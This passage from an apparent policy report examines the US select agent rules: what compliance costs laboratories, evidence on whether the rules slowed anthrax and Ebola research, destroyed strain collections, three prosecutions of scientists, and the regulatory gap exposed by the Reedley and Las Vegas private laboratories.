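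Incident reporting also relies on people noticing what went wrong. A mild infection may look like flu, and nobody may connect a sick neighbor with a laboratory. The Texas A&M workers exposed to Q fever were identified only because someone tested their blood. A laboratory also cannot report the loss of something it has forgotten. In July 2014 NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus. The vials had been there throughout the program's first 11 years without turning up in any inventory, inspection or incident report.

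## What compliance costs laboratories

Registered laboratories have to install locks, write plans and pay new staff while they wait for clearance, mostly without dedicated federal funding. The government estimated these costs when it wrote the first rules in 2002, but laboratories have since reported much higher costs, partly because later amendments added new duties.

### The government's estimate

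Before the 2002 interim rule, CDC contacted a number of laboratories to find out what safeguards they already had, and then estimated the cost the rule would add. HHS put the total at $41 million a year, or about $50,000 for each of the 817 entities it expected to register. These figures include yearly costs and initial spending spread over 20 years.

HHS's median estimates ranged from $9,300 to $201,000 a year, apparently depending on the type of laboratory. The first year would cost from $23,400 for a small company with a BSL-3 laboratory to $730,400 for a medium-sized university. HHS did not explain this gap in its published summary, but universities gave access to more people and had less consistent security.

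More than 60 percent of the cost came from four initial tasks: restricting access to agents and work areas, developing and carrying out a security plan, doing the same for a safety plan, and getting existing staff through the FBI's checks. HHS expected small entities to spend no more than 3 percent of their revenue at the start and 1 percent a year over the long run.

HHS counted only what laboratories would spend beyond their existing practices. This is a sensible way to judge a new rule, but it understates the cost for a laboratory that starts with no safeguards. The summary also gives no figure for delayed research or for what CDC, APHIS and the FBI spend running the program. When commenters argued that the security rules would hinder collaboration, HHS replied in the Federal Register in 2005 that it had considered this among the costs it could not quantify, and it kept the rules.

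HHS did not estimate the rules' benefits in dollars, but it listed what the anthrax letters had cost. The postal service lost about $2 billion in revenue and faced up to $3 billion in costs for cleanup and mail-sanitizing equipment. Decontaminating one Senate office building cost more than $23 million. At $41 million a year, the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack on this scale about every 120 years. That is a low threshold, but there is no good evidence on whether the rules meet it.

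In 2005, HHS relaxed the interim rule's requirement that laboratories inspect every package entering or leaving an area with select agents, limiting it to suspicious packages. But it declined to review security plans before laboratories paid for the equipment, so a laboratory could install a system and learn only at its inspection that the system was inadequate.

### What laboratories say they spend

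The government's 2002 figures predate the Tier 1 rules of 2012 and the inactivation rules of 2017. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), sponsored by the U.S. Air Force Academy, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked researchers, safety officers, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories what these amendments had cost them. The team spoke with a limited number of people and described its findings as illustrative, so its figures do not establish what a typical laboratory pays. The sample may also overrepresent people frustrated by the rules, since they may be more willing to talk about them.

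Earlier surveys of researchers don't fill this gap, because most predate the Tier 1 rules and most did not separate the effects of regulation from those of changes in research funding.

**Buildings and guards.** Since 2012 a laboratory with a Tier 1 agent has needed three physical barriers around its stocks instead of two, and an intrusion detection system covering all its registered space. Guards or police must be able to respond to a breach within 15 minutes. One university singled out the intrusion detection system as a major expense. The Defense Department had already required strict security at institutions it funded, so they often spent little. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories faced some of the largest upgrades because their buildings are about 40 years old on average.

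HHS had expected most of the cost to come at the beginning. But Berger and colleagues found that maintaining security equipment costs about as much as buying and installing it, though they don't say over what period.

The FBI's background check on a new employee takes one to a few months for a U.S. citizen and can take much longer for a foreign national. The laboratory pays the employee's salary in the meantime, although the employee can do little or no work with select agents. Some laboratories have stopped hiring foreign staff for this reason.

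Background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents can cost more than $2,000 a person. Some institutions also choose to pay for a psychiatrist to review each person every year, which the regulations do not require.

After HHS tightened the inactivation rules in 2017, laboratories in practice had to repeat old experiments because they needed their own validation data, though HHS did not explicitly order them to. This work cost about $100,000 for a laboratory validating procedures for two BSL-2 agents, and several million dollars for one with multiple procedures for each of several agents.

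Bacteria took weeks to test and viruses took many months. To check whether any live virus remains, scientists add the treated sample to living cells and see whether the cells become infected. The chemicals that kill the virus also poison the cells, so scientists have to dilute the sample first, which makes small amounts of surviving virus harder to detect.

In its guidance, the program encouraged laboratories to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible" but set no specific standard. Some biosafety committees, unsure what inspectors would accept, withheld approval or demanded extremely strict results. Almost a year after the rule came out, several virus laboratories still had no approved procedure. Demanding better tests was reasonable after the Dugway shipments, but a clearer standard would probably have made them cheaper.

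In 2002 HHS estimated that a laboratory with one lead scientist and one agent would spend just under 13 hours a year on forms and basic records. One researcher told Berger's team that administrative work took up as much as 20 to 25 percent of his time, which would be 400 to 500 hours in a 2,000-hour working year.

These figures measure different things. HHS left out the time it takes to write and revise safety and security plans, and the researcher may have had an unusually complicated laboratory. But laboratories also had reasons to spend more time than HHS expected. Inspectors sometimes interpreted a rule differently from one year to the next, and laboratories had to rewrite their documents. Safety offices at several institutions hired staff to handle the 2012 changes, and those employees were still busy with routine compliance years later.

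### Who pays

Many companies avoid these costs by not registering. Small and medium-sized firms that develop drugs and vaccines against select agents usually hire contract research organizations, which run experiments for other companies. At least one large pharmaceutical company has closed some of its own select agent laboratories and moved the work to contractors. The contractors pay for the locks and vetting and charge higher fees to cover them. The federal government funds most of this development, so it pays the higher fees and gets less research for the same money unless the biodefense budget grows.

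Universities generally pay for security and vetting from institutional funds, and no federal grant covers the upkeep of their security equipment. Because the inactivation tests were experiments, however, universities paid for them from research grants or budgets, which left scientists with less money for the work they had planned.

State public health laboratories pay most of the cost of compliance themselves, with a little help from CDC's emergency preparedness grants. A university can reduce its vetting costs by moving Tier 1 work into separate rooms and giving fewer people access. Many state laboratories cannot do this because their staff test for many different agents in shared open rooms, so nearly everyone would need vetting. The cost of vetting was a major reason that several state laboratories have given up their Tier 1 agents or left the program.

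HHS wrote in 2002 that its rule would have "no consequential effect" on state, local or tribal governments. This may have been fair at the time, since the complaints about vetting mainly concern the rules added in 2012.

The next table combines the average number of approvals per entity in 2024 with a cost of $2,000 a person. It assumes that everyone with access needs Tier 1 vetting, which is not true of every laboratory.

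| Type of entity | Approvals per entity | Cost of vetting everyone | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 31 | $62,000 | The company, or its clients if it is a contractor |
| Academic | 43 | $86,000 | The university |
| State or local government | 15 | $30,000 | The laboratory's own budget |

The state laboratory pays the least, but a laboratory that had to vet everyone who shares its rooms could pay much more than $30,000. Federal laboratories differ because the government funds their security directly or indirectly.

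### An example: the botulism company

The small company that wants five milligrams of botulinum neurotoxin would be acquiring a Tier 1 agent. Suppose it already has a suitable BSL-3 laboratory, three people need access (the number HHS gave as typical at smaller companies), and it keeps no inactivated material for later use, so it does not have to validate an inactivation method.

| Cost | Basis | Amount |
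|---|---|---|
| First registration | HHS's recent estimate of a biosafety officer's time, 12 hours a week for eight months | $29,000 |
| Tier 1 vetting | Three people at $2,000 each | $6,000 |
| Security and other setup | HHS's full 2002 first-year estimate for a small company | $23,400 |
| **Initial total** | | **$58,400** |
| Lead scientist's paperwork, each year | 20 percent of 2,000 hours, at $70 an hour | $28,000 |

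The hourly rate is derived from HHS's estimate for the biosafety officer. The initial total counts some work twice, because the 2002 figure already included writing the plans. But it leaves out inflation since 2002 and the extra barriers and alarms that Tier 1 agents now require, and these could easily add more than the double counting does.

The yearly figure is much less certain. If the scientist needed only the 13 hours that HHS assumed in 2002, the time would cost about $900 instead of $28,000. A company with one toxin and three people would probably spend an amount between the two, plus the cost of maintaining its security equipment.

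If the company later decided to grow the bacterium and keep killed samples, testing its method of killing the bacterium might add about $50,000, assuming that testing for one agent costs half as much as for two. If it had to build a BSL-3 laboratory first, the total would be far higher.

HHS predicted that costs for small entities would not exceed 3 percent of revenue. An initial cost of $58,400 reaches that ceiling for a company with sales of about $1.9 million, and a company developing its first product may have no sales. Such a company could avoid registration by hiring a contractor, but it would then pay a share of the contractor's compliance costs and have less control over its experiments.

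### Laboratories that left

The number of registered entities fell by about a fifth, from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 at the end of 2024. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, it rose in only two of those years, by one in 2022 and by four in 2024.

From 2015 to 2024, 105 entities withdrew from the program. Of these, 27 left in 2015 and 16 in 2016, saying that their research had changed, that they had moved the work to another institution, or that they wanted less administrative work. Only three left in 2024, and all said they no longer needed select agents.

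These explanations don't show how much cost mattered, because a company that hires a contractor to avoid the expense of security can truthfully say that it no longer needs the agents. But the people who spoke to Berger's team said the cost of maintaining and upgrading security was a major factor in many decisions to leave. Several veterinary laboratories also gave up their registration partly because they feared penalties for paperwork mistakes.

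A laboratory may leave the program because a grant ends or its only select agent scientist retires, regardless of the rules. The number of exits can understate the burden, because it leaves out laboratories that stay but cut their staff, those that give up only their Tier 1 agents, and those that never apply.

New registrations have been rare. The figures imply that about 17 entities joined from 2016 to 2024, seven of them in 2024, assuming entities left the program only by withdrawing. The program has shrunk partly because few laboratories replaced those that left. Berger and colleagues reported that security costs had discouraged some institutions from joining or returning, though their interviews cannot show how many.

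Some of the decline may have made the country safer. A laboratory has to give up its agents to withdraw, so each exit leaves one fewer place where someone could steal them or have an accident. The gain is clearest when a laboratory gives up stocks it rarely used, and less certain when the agents move to a larger laboratory, where more people may have access to them.

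## Whether the rules held back research

The number of laboratories that left the program does not show how the rules affected research, because a laboratory that left may have been doing important work or almost none. The main attempt to measure the effect came from Carnegie Mellon University. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola virus from before and after 2002. It found that the field grew after the laws passed, but each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers.

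### Papers, people and dollars

The team used the publication record to count the papers published each year, the scientists who wrote them, and the authors new to the field. It used shared authorship to map which organizations worked together. It left out papers that the rules could not affect, such as review articles. It also separated papers whose research required live, virulent microbes from the rest, because a scientist who works with an excluded vaccine strain, for example, does not have to register.

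For comparison, the team chose *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and is not a select agent. Anything that affected microbiology as a whole, such as rising salaries, should have affected *Klebsiella* research too.

The field grew after 2002 in papers, authors and new authors. More organizations worked on both anthrax and Ebola, and they collaborated more. Research did not collect around a few "gatekeeper" institutions with approved laboratories, although some people had expected it to. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) adds that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and that the Army collaborated much more than before.

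The team then compared the number of papers with the research funding recorded in two databases, one of NIH grants and one kept by the RAND Corporation. The next table uses the results reported by Stephen Morse in *Pathogen Security* (2015). Morse worked at CDC and had co-chaired the committee that drew up the framework for the 1996 transfer law, so he was not neutral, but he reports the figures for all three organisms. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

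| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before and after | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 to $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 to $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 to $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, gave a reporter rounder figures of a roughly fivefold increase for anthrax and a doubling for Ebola (Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*).

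Accounts of the study disagree about *Klebsiella*. In Graber's podcast transcript, *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, its figures stay the same, while Morse reports that they fell from 26 papers to 17. Morse is probably more reliable because he gives the numbers. If he is right, some of the rise in the cost of select agent research had nothing to do with the rules. Relative to *Klebsiella* papers, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

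### What else changed after 2002

Congress began spending heavily on biodefense at almost the same time as it tightened the rules. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, had its bioterrorism research budget increase roughly sixfold in one year, from $270 million in fiscal year 2002 to between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. *Klebsiella* was not a bioterrorism priority, so a comparison with it cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money.

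The study's results imply that funding for anthrax research grew more than 5.7 times, since papers per dollar fell to about a sixth while the number of papers rose. Few fields could absorb that much money without producing fewer papers per dollar. Existing experts can run only so many experiments, and newcomers have to equip a laboratory and learn to handle the organism before they publish. Agencies also fund the most promising proposals first, so a sixfold budget pays for many weaker ones.

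Publication lag could cause the same drop in papers per dollar even if nobody became less productive. Suppose every million dollars yields 17 papers three years after the grant. If funding jumps sixfold, dividing this year's papers by this year's dollars gives fewer than three papers per million until the new papers appear. Papers should catch up once funding levels off, so lag explains an early drop better than a lasting one.

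The new money also paid for things that lead to few papers. The number of high-containment laboratories increased after 2001, according to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*, and a building grant adds to spending without producing a result to publish. Vaccine development also lowers the number of papers per dollar, since a company may spend millions testing one anthrax vaccine in monkeys and end up with a product but only a handful of papers.

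Morse made several of these objections. He pointed out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money had paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal studies in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Universities had also begun requiring scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants. This trend should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, and may help explain why it became more expensive.

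The difference between anthrax and Ebola also suggests that funding affected costs. The same federal rules covered both, yet the cost per paper rose more than twice as much for anthrax, the agent in the 2001 letters. But Ebola research already required maximum containment, so the rules may have added less to its costs because its laboratories had most of the necessary security before 2002.

The researchers Casman's team interviewed had little doubt that the rules were partly responsible. All of them complained about paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long and that money for experiments was going to cameras, guards and walls. If work that takes twice as long costs about twice as much, the rules could account for the whole increase for Ebola relative to *Klebsiella*, but only about half of the increase for anthrax. This estimate probably overstates the effect, since it relies on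 the researchers who reported the longest delays.

The Carnegie Mellon team acknowledged that its data were weak. It concluded that the laws had not seriously inhibited research on anthrax and Ebola but had made it less efficient. The evidence supports the first claim well, at least for the years the team studied. The laws probably did make research less efficient, but the two- to fivefold figure reflects the combined effect of the laws and the spending surge.

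### What a better comparison would need

The best comparison would be a pathogen that received the new money but was not subject to the new rules. NIAID's list of priority pathogens included some that were not select agents, such as dengue virus. If papers per dollar fell as steeply for dengue as for Ebola, the rules would be an unlikely explanation for the decline.

Researchers could also use the fact that agents joined and left the list at different times. HHS removed the fungus that causes Valley fever in 2012, for example, and *Brucella* came off the list in January 2025. If the rules are a heavy burden, research on an organism should become cheaper or more plentiful after it leaves the list, compared with research on similar organisms that stay. It is too early to test this with *Brucella*, because studies begun after the change are only starting to appear.

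Comparing anthrax research in Germany and the United States would also help to show how the new American rules affected the work. Germany passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001 and relied on older rules that already required scientists to get a state license to work with dangerous pathogens. The comparison would not be simple, because Germany also lacked America's surge in funding.

A new study should also trace each grant to the papers it produced, which would solve the problem of lag. It should leave out money for buildings and count vaccines, drugs and tests as well as papers. Berger and colleagues proposed a framework that starts with direct costs, then follows their indirect effects on laboratories and the consequences for national biodefense. They intended officials to use it both before and after adopting a policy. Using it beforehand would have been valuable in 2002, when HHS could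 have recorded how much select agent research was under way and what it cost.

### Foreign partners

Dias and colleagues found that joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax, but only in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Grant's press coverage of the study simplified these results, reporting that American laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola were collaborating less with foreign ones.

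This result would be strange if the select agent rules were the cause, because they restrict work with live, virulent bacteria the most. American scientists may have avoided foreign partners out of general caution, or the partners may have had their own reasons for not collaborating. Morse noted that the team had not established whether difficulty getting export licenses played a significant part. The team also found that American scientists dropped some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others, which a change in the total does not show.

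The interviews give clearer evidence that collaboration slowed. Researchers told the team that their partnerships had survived, but that restrictions on shipping organisms and entering laboratories made joint work more tedious, especially with foreigners. Morse summarizes a 2004 and 2005 survey by Sandia National Laboratories in which just over 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad.

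Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, described one such delay to Grant. An American soldier had died of Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever after being infected in Afghanistan, and a German institute had samples of the virus. Hensley's laboratory had been trying for nine months to have them shipped. She said other countries had adopted strict laws that mirrored the American ones, which made their scientists hesitate to share virus stocks.

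Foreign laboratories that American inspectors would not otherwise oversee could also face much of the same paperwork as American ones if they wanted American government contracts. For contracts involving select agents, NIAID's *Select Agent Review and Approval Procedure for New and Existing Contracts* required foreign institutions to agree to complete the American registration form within 30 days of a request.

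### Scientists who joined, left or stayed away

More scientists entered select agent research after 2002, but more of them also left. Dias and colleagues found that author turnover rose in this field but not in *Klebsiella* research. This could mean that newcomers left because of the rules. Morse suggested instead that many were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Both explanations may be true, and author lists don't record why someone stopped publishing in the field.

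At one point in the boom, more than 14,000 people were approved for select agents, including more than 7,200 for anthrax, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. Experienced anthrax researchers said they no longer knew everyone in their field. Some of the people approved for anthrax may not have worked on it, since everyone with access to a shared laboratory needs approval, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules had frightened most scientists away.

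According to Morse, more than one prominent scientist publicly announced that they would stop working with select agents. Others said that getting started had become much harder. Hensley told Grant that it took about a month to get clearance for a BSL-4 laboratory when she joined the Army institute in 1998, and that by 2010 a newcomer waited six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory for training. The Army has its own psychological and medical checks in addition to the federal rules, so most civilian laboratories would not have had delays this long. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff et al., 2012) also suggested that the federal and Army rules together had impeded BSL-4 work.

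People who never enter a field are the hardest to count. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued in *Microbial threat lists* (2010) that scientists with a choice will tend to work where there are fewer rules, and that the most capable scientists have the most choice. They conceded there was no good way to measure work that nobody does, but they offered an indirect test.

The anthrax bacterium makes toxins and a capsule, a coating that protects it from the immune system. The Sterne strain, which makes the toxins but has no capsule, is excluded from the select agent list, so anyone can use it to study the toxins. Every strain with a capsule was on the list. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found 1,049 papers for "anthracis toxin" and 171 for "anthracis capsule". Casadevall and Relman thought the rules were the most likely explanation for the gap, since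 both parts matter for causing disease.

This is suggestive, but the test has weaknesses. Casadevall and Relman called the gap tenfold, although by their own numbers it is about sixfold. They did not separate papers published before the rules from later ones, so the toxins may always have been the more popular subject. Scientists also study the toxins for reasons unrelated to anthrax, including possible cancer treatments, as they mention. Comparing the ratio before and after the rules would be more convincing.

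One proposal was to take a weakened anthrax strain with a capsule off the list. The Pasteur strain, which lacks the toxins, would be a natural choice, but it was still listed after the 2025 revision. Some caution is reasonable because a skilled scientist might be able to combine it with the unregulated Sterne strain to recreate the dangerous form.

Casadevall and Relman also described two circular problems for researchers. The government is more likely to list an agent that has no vaccine or treatment, and listing it makes one harder to develop. A scientist who wants a weakened strain excluded from the rules may need new experiments to prove that it is harmless, and has to do them under those same rules. Low demand for exclusions therefore would not prove that the current ones are adequate.

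Morse cites a survey in which 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate select agents. Respondents considered the FBI's records check the most effective part of the system, but many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The survey may not have reached people who had left the field because of the rules, and they may have answered differently.

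### Destroyed collections

Microbiologists keep collections of strains from different places and years. Comparing the strains can show how a disease is evolving or help investigators trace the source of an attack, as the FBI tried to do with the anthrax letters. Soon after 2001, scientists began to hear that colleagues were destroying collections to avoid the new rules.

The only count of destroyed collections comes from *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List* (Casadevall and Imperiale, 2010), which confirmed at least 13 cases through a questionnaire sent to microbiologists. The cases involved viruses, bacteria and fungi. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told a reporter that the survey may have missed cases and that he could not say what share of strains had been lost (KUNC, *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists*,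 2011). The survey also cannot show whether the losses were irreplaceable.

Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist at the University of Nebraska, destroyed her cultures of *Rathayibacter toxicus*, a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to livestock, after the government added it to the select agent list. She could not get funding for the required security. Duplicates survived in a government laboratory at Fort Detrick, so science lost little in her case, but she told KUNC that she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples.

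*Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, in Popular Science, reports that Iowa State University destroyed its entire anthrax collection and that John Collier, a leading anthrax researcher at Harvard, destroyed his only strain. Iowa State acted in October 2001, about two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law, so later rules cannot have caused its decision, which reflects the alarm after the anthrax letters.

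John Galgiani, who directs a center for the study of Valley fever at the University of Arizona, relied on laboratories that sent him patient samples. The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* reported that these laboratories had started destroying the samples because the rules on transporting them were so burdensome. Valley fever was infecting about 50,000 people a year, mostly through desert dust, and people could already find the fungus that causes it in the soil. This is probably the clearest example of the rules obstructing research with little security benefit, and HHS eventually took the fungus off the list.

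CDC responded that it helped scientists transfer their microbes to laboratories that could legally keep them, and often helped pay for shipping. Casadevall agreed that transfers were possible but said busy doctors could not spare the effort to arrange special transport and complete the forms. An unregistered hospital facing the seven-day deadline can destroy a sample more easily than transfer it. The White House science office urged scientists to send dormant stocks to a federal facility at Edgewood, Maryland, but scientists could not get them back once sent.

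It is also hard to know how many collections would have disappeared anyway. According to *Preserving US microbe collections sparks future discoveries*, collections are often lost when a professor retires, dies or changes subject, or when funding lapses. Morse made the same point about the years before the rules. The rules caused or hastened the 13 confirmed losses, but there is no total to compare them with.

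### Foral, Butler and Kurtz

Scientists who feared the new laws often cited three prosecutions, but only one involved a crime that Congress created after the anthrax letters.

Tomas Foral, a University of Connecticut student, had two vials of anthrax-infected cow tissue in his freezer. Popular Science reported that a professor had asked him to clear out a broken freezer, and he took this to mean saving what was useful and destroying the rest. The professor told the FBI he had assumed that Foral destroyed everything. The dean of the agricultural college said students learned to keep samples unless they had duplicates.

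Prosecutors charged Foral in July 2002 under the PATRIOT Act with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification. They argued that he had never done research on anthrax and had no plans to. He faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The FBI had found the vials in November 2001, only a few weeks after the act made keeping them a crime. The tissue posed no direct threat, although someone could have grown anthrax from it.

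Foral accepted a deal that involved meetings with a probation officer, community service and a letter in his military training file describing his "illegal activities", though he was not convicted of anything. He hoped to become a military doctor, and said he had no choice because he could not afford lawyers. The government had a legitimate interest in controlling anthrax that nobody knew about, but ordering the vials destroyed would have served it just as well.

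Thomas Butler, a prominent plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI sent dozens of agents to Lubbock. Butler then signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it. Popular Science reported before his trial that he had allegedly made the false report because he had forgotten to document the destruction properly.

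Prosecutors charged Butler with 69 crimes, relying mainly on older laws against false statements, smuggling, illegal exports and fraud. In December 2003 the jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of smuggling plague samples into the country. It convicted him on 47 counts, three of them for sending a package of plague bacteria to Tanzania without an export license and with a misleading description. The other 44 concerned money, mostly clinical trial payments from drug companies, which should have gone through the university. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

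Many scientists thought that prosecutors had added the financial charges to punish Butler for the missing vials. This is plausible because the university and the government examined his finances only after the plague scare. But the jury convicted him of fraud, so the case is weak evidence that scientists go to prison for honest inventory mistakes.

Steven Kurtz was an art professor at the University at Buffalo who made works about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, emergency workers noticed petri dishes and laboratory equipment in their home, and the FBI searched the home. Investigators considered charges under the biological weapons law, but a grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud. The indictment also named Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, who had ordered about $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz from the American Type Culture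 Collection.

The bacteria were two generally harmless species, and neither was a select agent. Prosecutors used the approach they had used against Larry Wayne Harris in 1995, arguing that the buyers had deceived the supplier about who would use the material. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a $500 fine. A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in April 2008 because the indictment, even if true, did not describe a crime.

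Kurtz's case shows how suspicious investigators had become of people who handled microbes, but the program's rules played no part in it. The three cases cannot show that these rules regularly send honest scientists to prison. The cases could still have changed how scientists behaved, because people react to the risk they perceive. Collier said of the Foral case, "Certainly it puts a chill over anyone trying to do research." Ronald Atlas, by then president of the American Society for Microbiology, complained that scientists were used to having 30 days to correct a violation, not to the threat of prison. Registered laboratories now usually get time to correct their mistakes, but Foral was not working under a registration.

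### Funding against fear

Barbara Johnson, then president of the American Biological Safety Association, dismissed the warnings. She told Popular Science that laboratories had long faced prison terms and large fines under workplace safety law. She predicted that any early drop in research would reverse when the bioterrorism money arrived, because institutions that complied with the rules could expand and others would want to join them. The growth that Dias and colleagues later measured supports her prediction.

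The critics were also partly right. Martin Hugh-Jones, who coordinated a World Health Organization group on anthrax, told Grant that the paperwork was making meaningful research almost impossible. Publication counts show that this was an exaggeration for the field as a whole, but a field can grow while some scientists, especially those without biodefense grants, are driven out. Vidaver and Galgiani worked on diseases found in grass and desert dust, which had little to do with the money flowing into anthrax. The rules probably did the most damage to this kind of research. The Carnegie Mellon study covered only two of the most heavily funded agents, so it could not detect that damage.

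Growth in research also brings risks that a count of papers does not measure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that thousands of people were working with dangerous agents for the first time, and listed accidents that had followed. In 2004, for example, a children's hospital laboratory in Oakland, California, received live anthrax by mistake. If the rules discouraged some inexperienced laboratories from starting this work, fewer papers might have been worth accepting.

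The expansion did not last. According to Morse, the program had more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012. At the end of 2024 it had 230 entities and 8,902 people. Among other changes in between, the government introduced the Tier 1 rules and removed some agents from the list. Laboratories also had an incentive to give fewer people access. The decline does not prove that laboratories did less research, but because of it, a study ending before 2010 cannot settle how the rules affect research today.

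Newer studies do not settle whether the rules held back research. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* (2022) counted papers from 1991 to 2021 and found a significant increase after 2000, with the United States publishing the most. It attributed the rise to the anthrax letters and did not try to estimate the rules' effect. France also has very strict rules on pathogens, backed by criminal penalties. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (2024) argued that, after more than ten years of these rules, it was worth evaluating how they had affected research on anthrax and the other agents they cover.

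## Laboratories and work that the rules do not reach

A laboratory outside the program can work with any pathogen that is not on the select agent list. If it also takes no federal money, it may need no federal biosafety license. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year worldwide, but the bacterium that causes it is not a select agent, and neither are HIV or the dengue and hepatitis C viruses.

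Nobody knows how much work falls into this gap. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that would count as high-risk under the policies that apply to federally funded work. The White House revised those policies in 2024 but only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures.

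### The rules that private laboratories must follow

The select agent rules bind private companies, and so does the PATRIOT Act's ban on possessing any biological agent without a peaceful justification. KVPR's *Few cities join Fresno County ordinance to regulate biolabs* (2026) therefore makes a common mistake when it claims that neither the states nor the federal government regulate private laboratories.

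Other laws cover particular activities with unlisted microbes. Federal workplace safety rules protect employees who handle blood or infectious material, with extra requirements for laboratories that grow HIV or hepatitis B virus for research. California also has a workplace standard for laboratories that handle airborne germs. Anyone who imports infectious material needs a CDC permit, and federal transport rules govern its packaging. A laboratory that tests patients' samples to diagnose disease needs federal certification, and a company that sells the tests must meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. Private laboratories must follow the same local building, fire and waste codes as other businesses.

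None of these laws requires every private laboratory to tell a regulator that it has opened and which organisms it keeps. Most also depend on someone noticing a problem. A workplace inspector cannot visit a laboratory that nobody knows about. Federal workplace safety law also does not protect a person working alone in a garage, because that person is not an employee.

### The Reedley warehouse

Reedley is a farm town of about 25,000 people near Fresno, California. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. The Los Angeles Times article *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* reports that inside she found about 1,000 laboratory mice, workers filling pregnancy test kits, and vials labeled in English, Mandarin or code. Some labels read "Malaria" or "HIV", and one refrigerator was labeled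 "Ebola".

According to the county's application for a warrant to clear the building, CDC concluded that at least 20 potentially infectious agents were present, including dengue, hepatitis B and C, rubella and herpes simplex viruses. But nobody tested the vials, so CDC presumably relied on the labels.

The labels largely determined whether the program had any authority. Most of the named agents are not on the list, and a private company could legally keep them without registering. Ebola virus is listed, so keeping it unregistered would have been a crime. The county's application also mentioned "SARS coronavirus", which could mean either the listed virus from 2003 or the unlisted one that causes COVID-19. The company sold COVID-19 tests, so the label probably referred to the unlisted one, but only testing the material could have settled it.

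A company that makes diagnostic kits needs pathogen samples to check that its tests work. That could explain many of the vials, but not how the company stored them. Officials found nearly 40 household refrigerators and badly stored chemicals.

Fourteen agencies took 76 days, from April to July 2023, to inspect and clear the laboratory, which cost Reedley more than $310,000. Officials destroyed the biological material during the cleanup, months before prosecutors filed any charges, so probably no one will ever establish what most of the vials contained.

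Local officials blamed CDC for much of the difficulty. Nicole Zieba, Reedley's city manager, said the city had tried to warn the federal government and received "such a poor response from the CDC", according to CBS News' *Bio lab found in Las Vegas is similar to scene discovered* (2026). She added that the agency almost seemed to want nothing to do with the laboratory. CDC did help to identify what the warehouse appeared to contain, and it had no general power to regulate unlisted pathogens in a private building. But the label on the refrigerator named one of the program's most dangerous agents, which was a good reason to test its contents before anyone destroyed them.

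After an investigation, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2023 that it had found "significant gaps in our nation's defenses and pathogen-related regulations" and warned that someone could exploit them. It also found that Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, had received more than $1.3 million from banks in China over a few years. The committee considered these payments suspicious because a business importing Chinese test kits should have been sending money to China.

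Zhu is a Chinese citizen who managed state-controlled companies in China before moving to Canada. His lawyer, Anthony Capozzi, denied that he was an agent of the Chinese government and said he had applied for asylum in the United States. The payments are a reason to investigate, but they do not show what the laboratory was for. The committee's point about gaps in the law holds even if the business was only a fraud.

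### The Las Vegas search

On January 31, 2026, police and federal agents searched a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned, according to investigators. He had offered it as collateral for bail and had phoned it about 400 times in the year before the search. In a locked garage, officers found refrigerators, a freezer, a centrifuge and containers of unknown liquids. They sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal laboratory in Maryland. The sheriff said the items looked like those described in the Reedley investigation.

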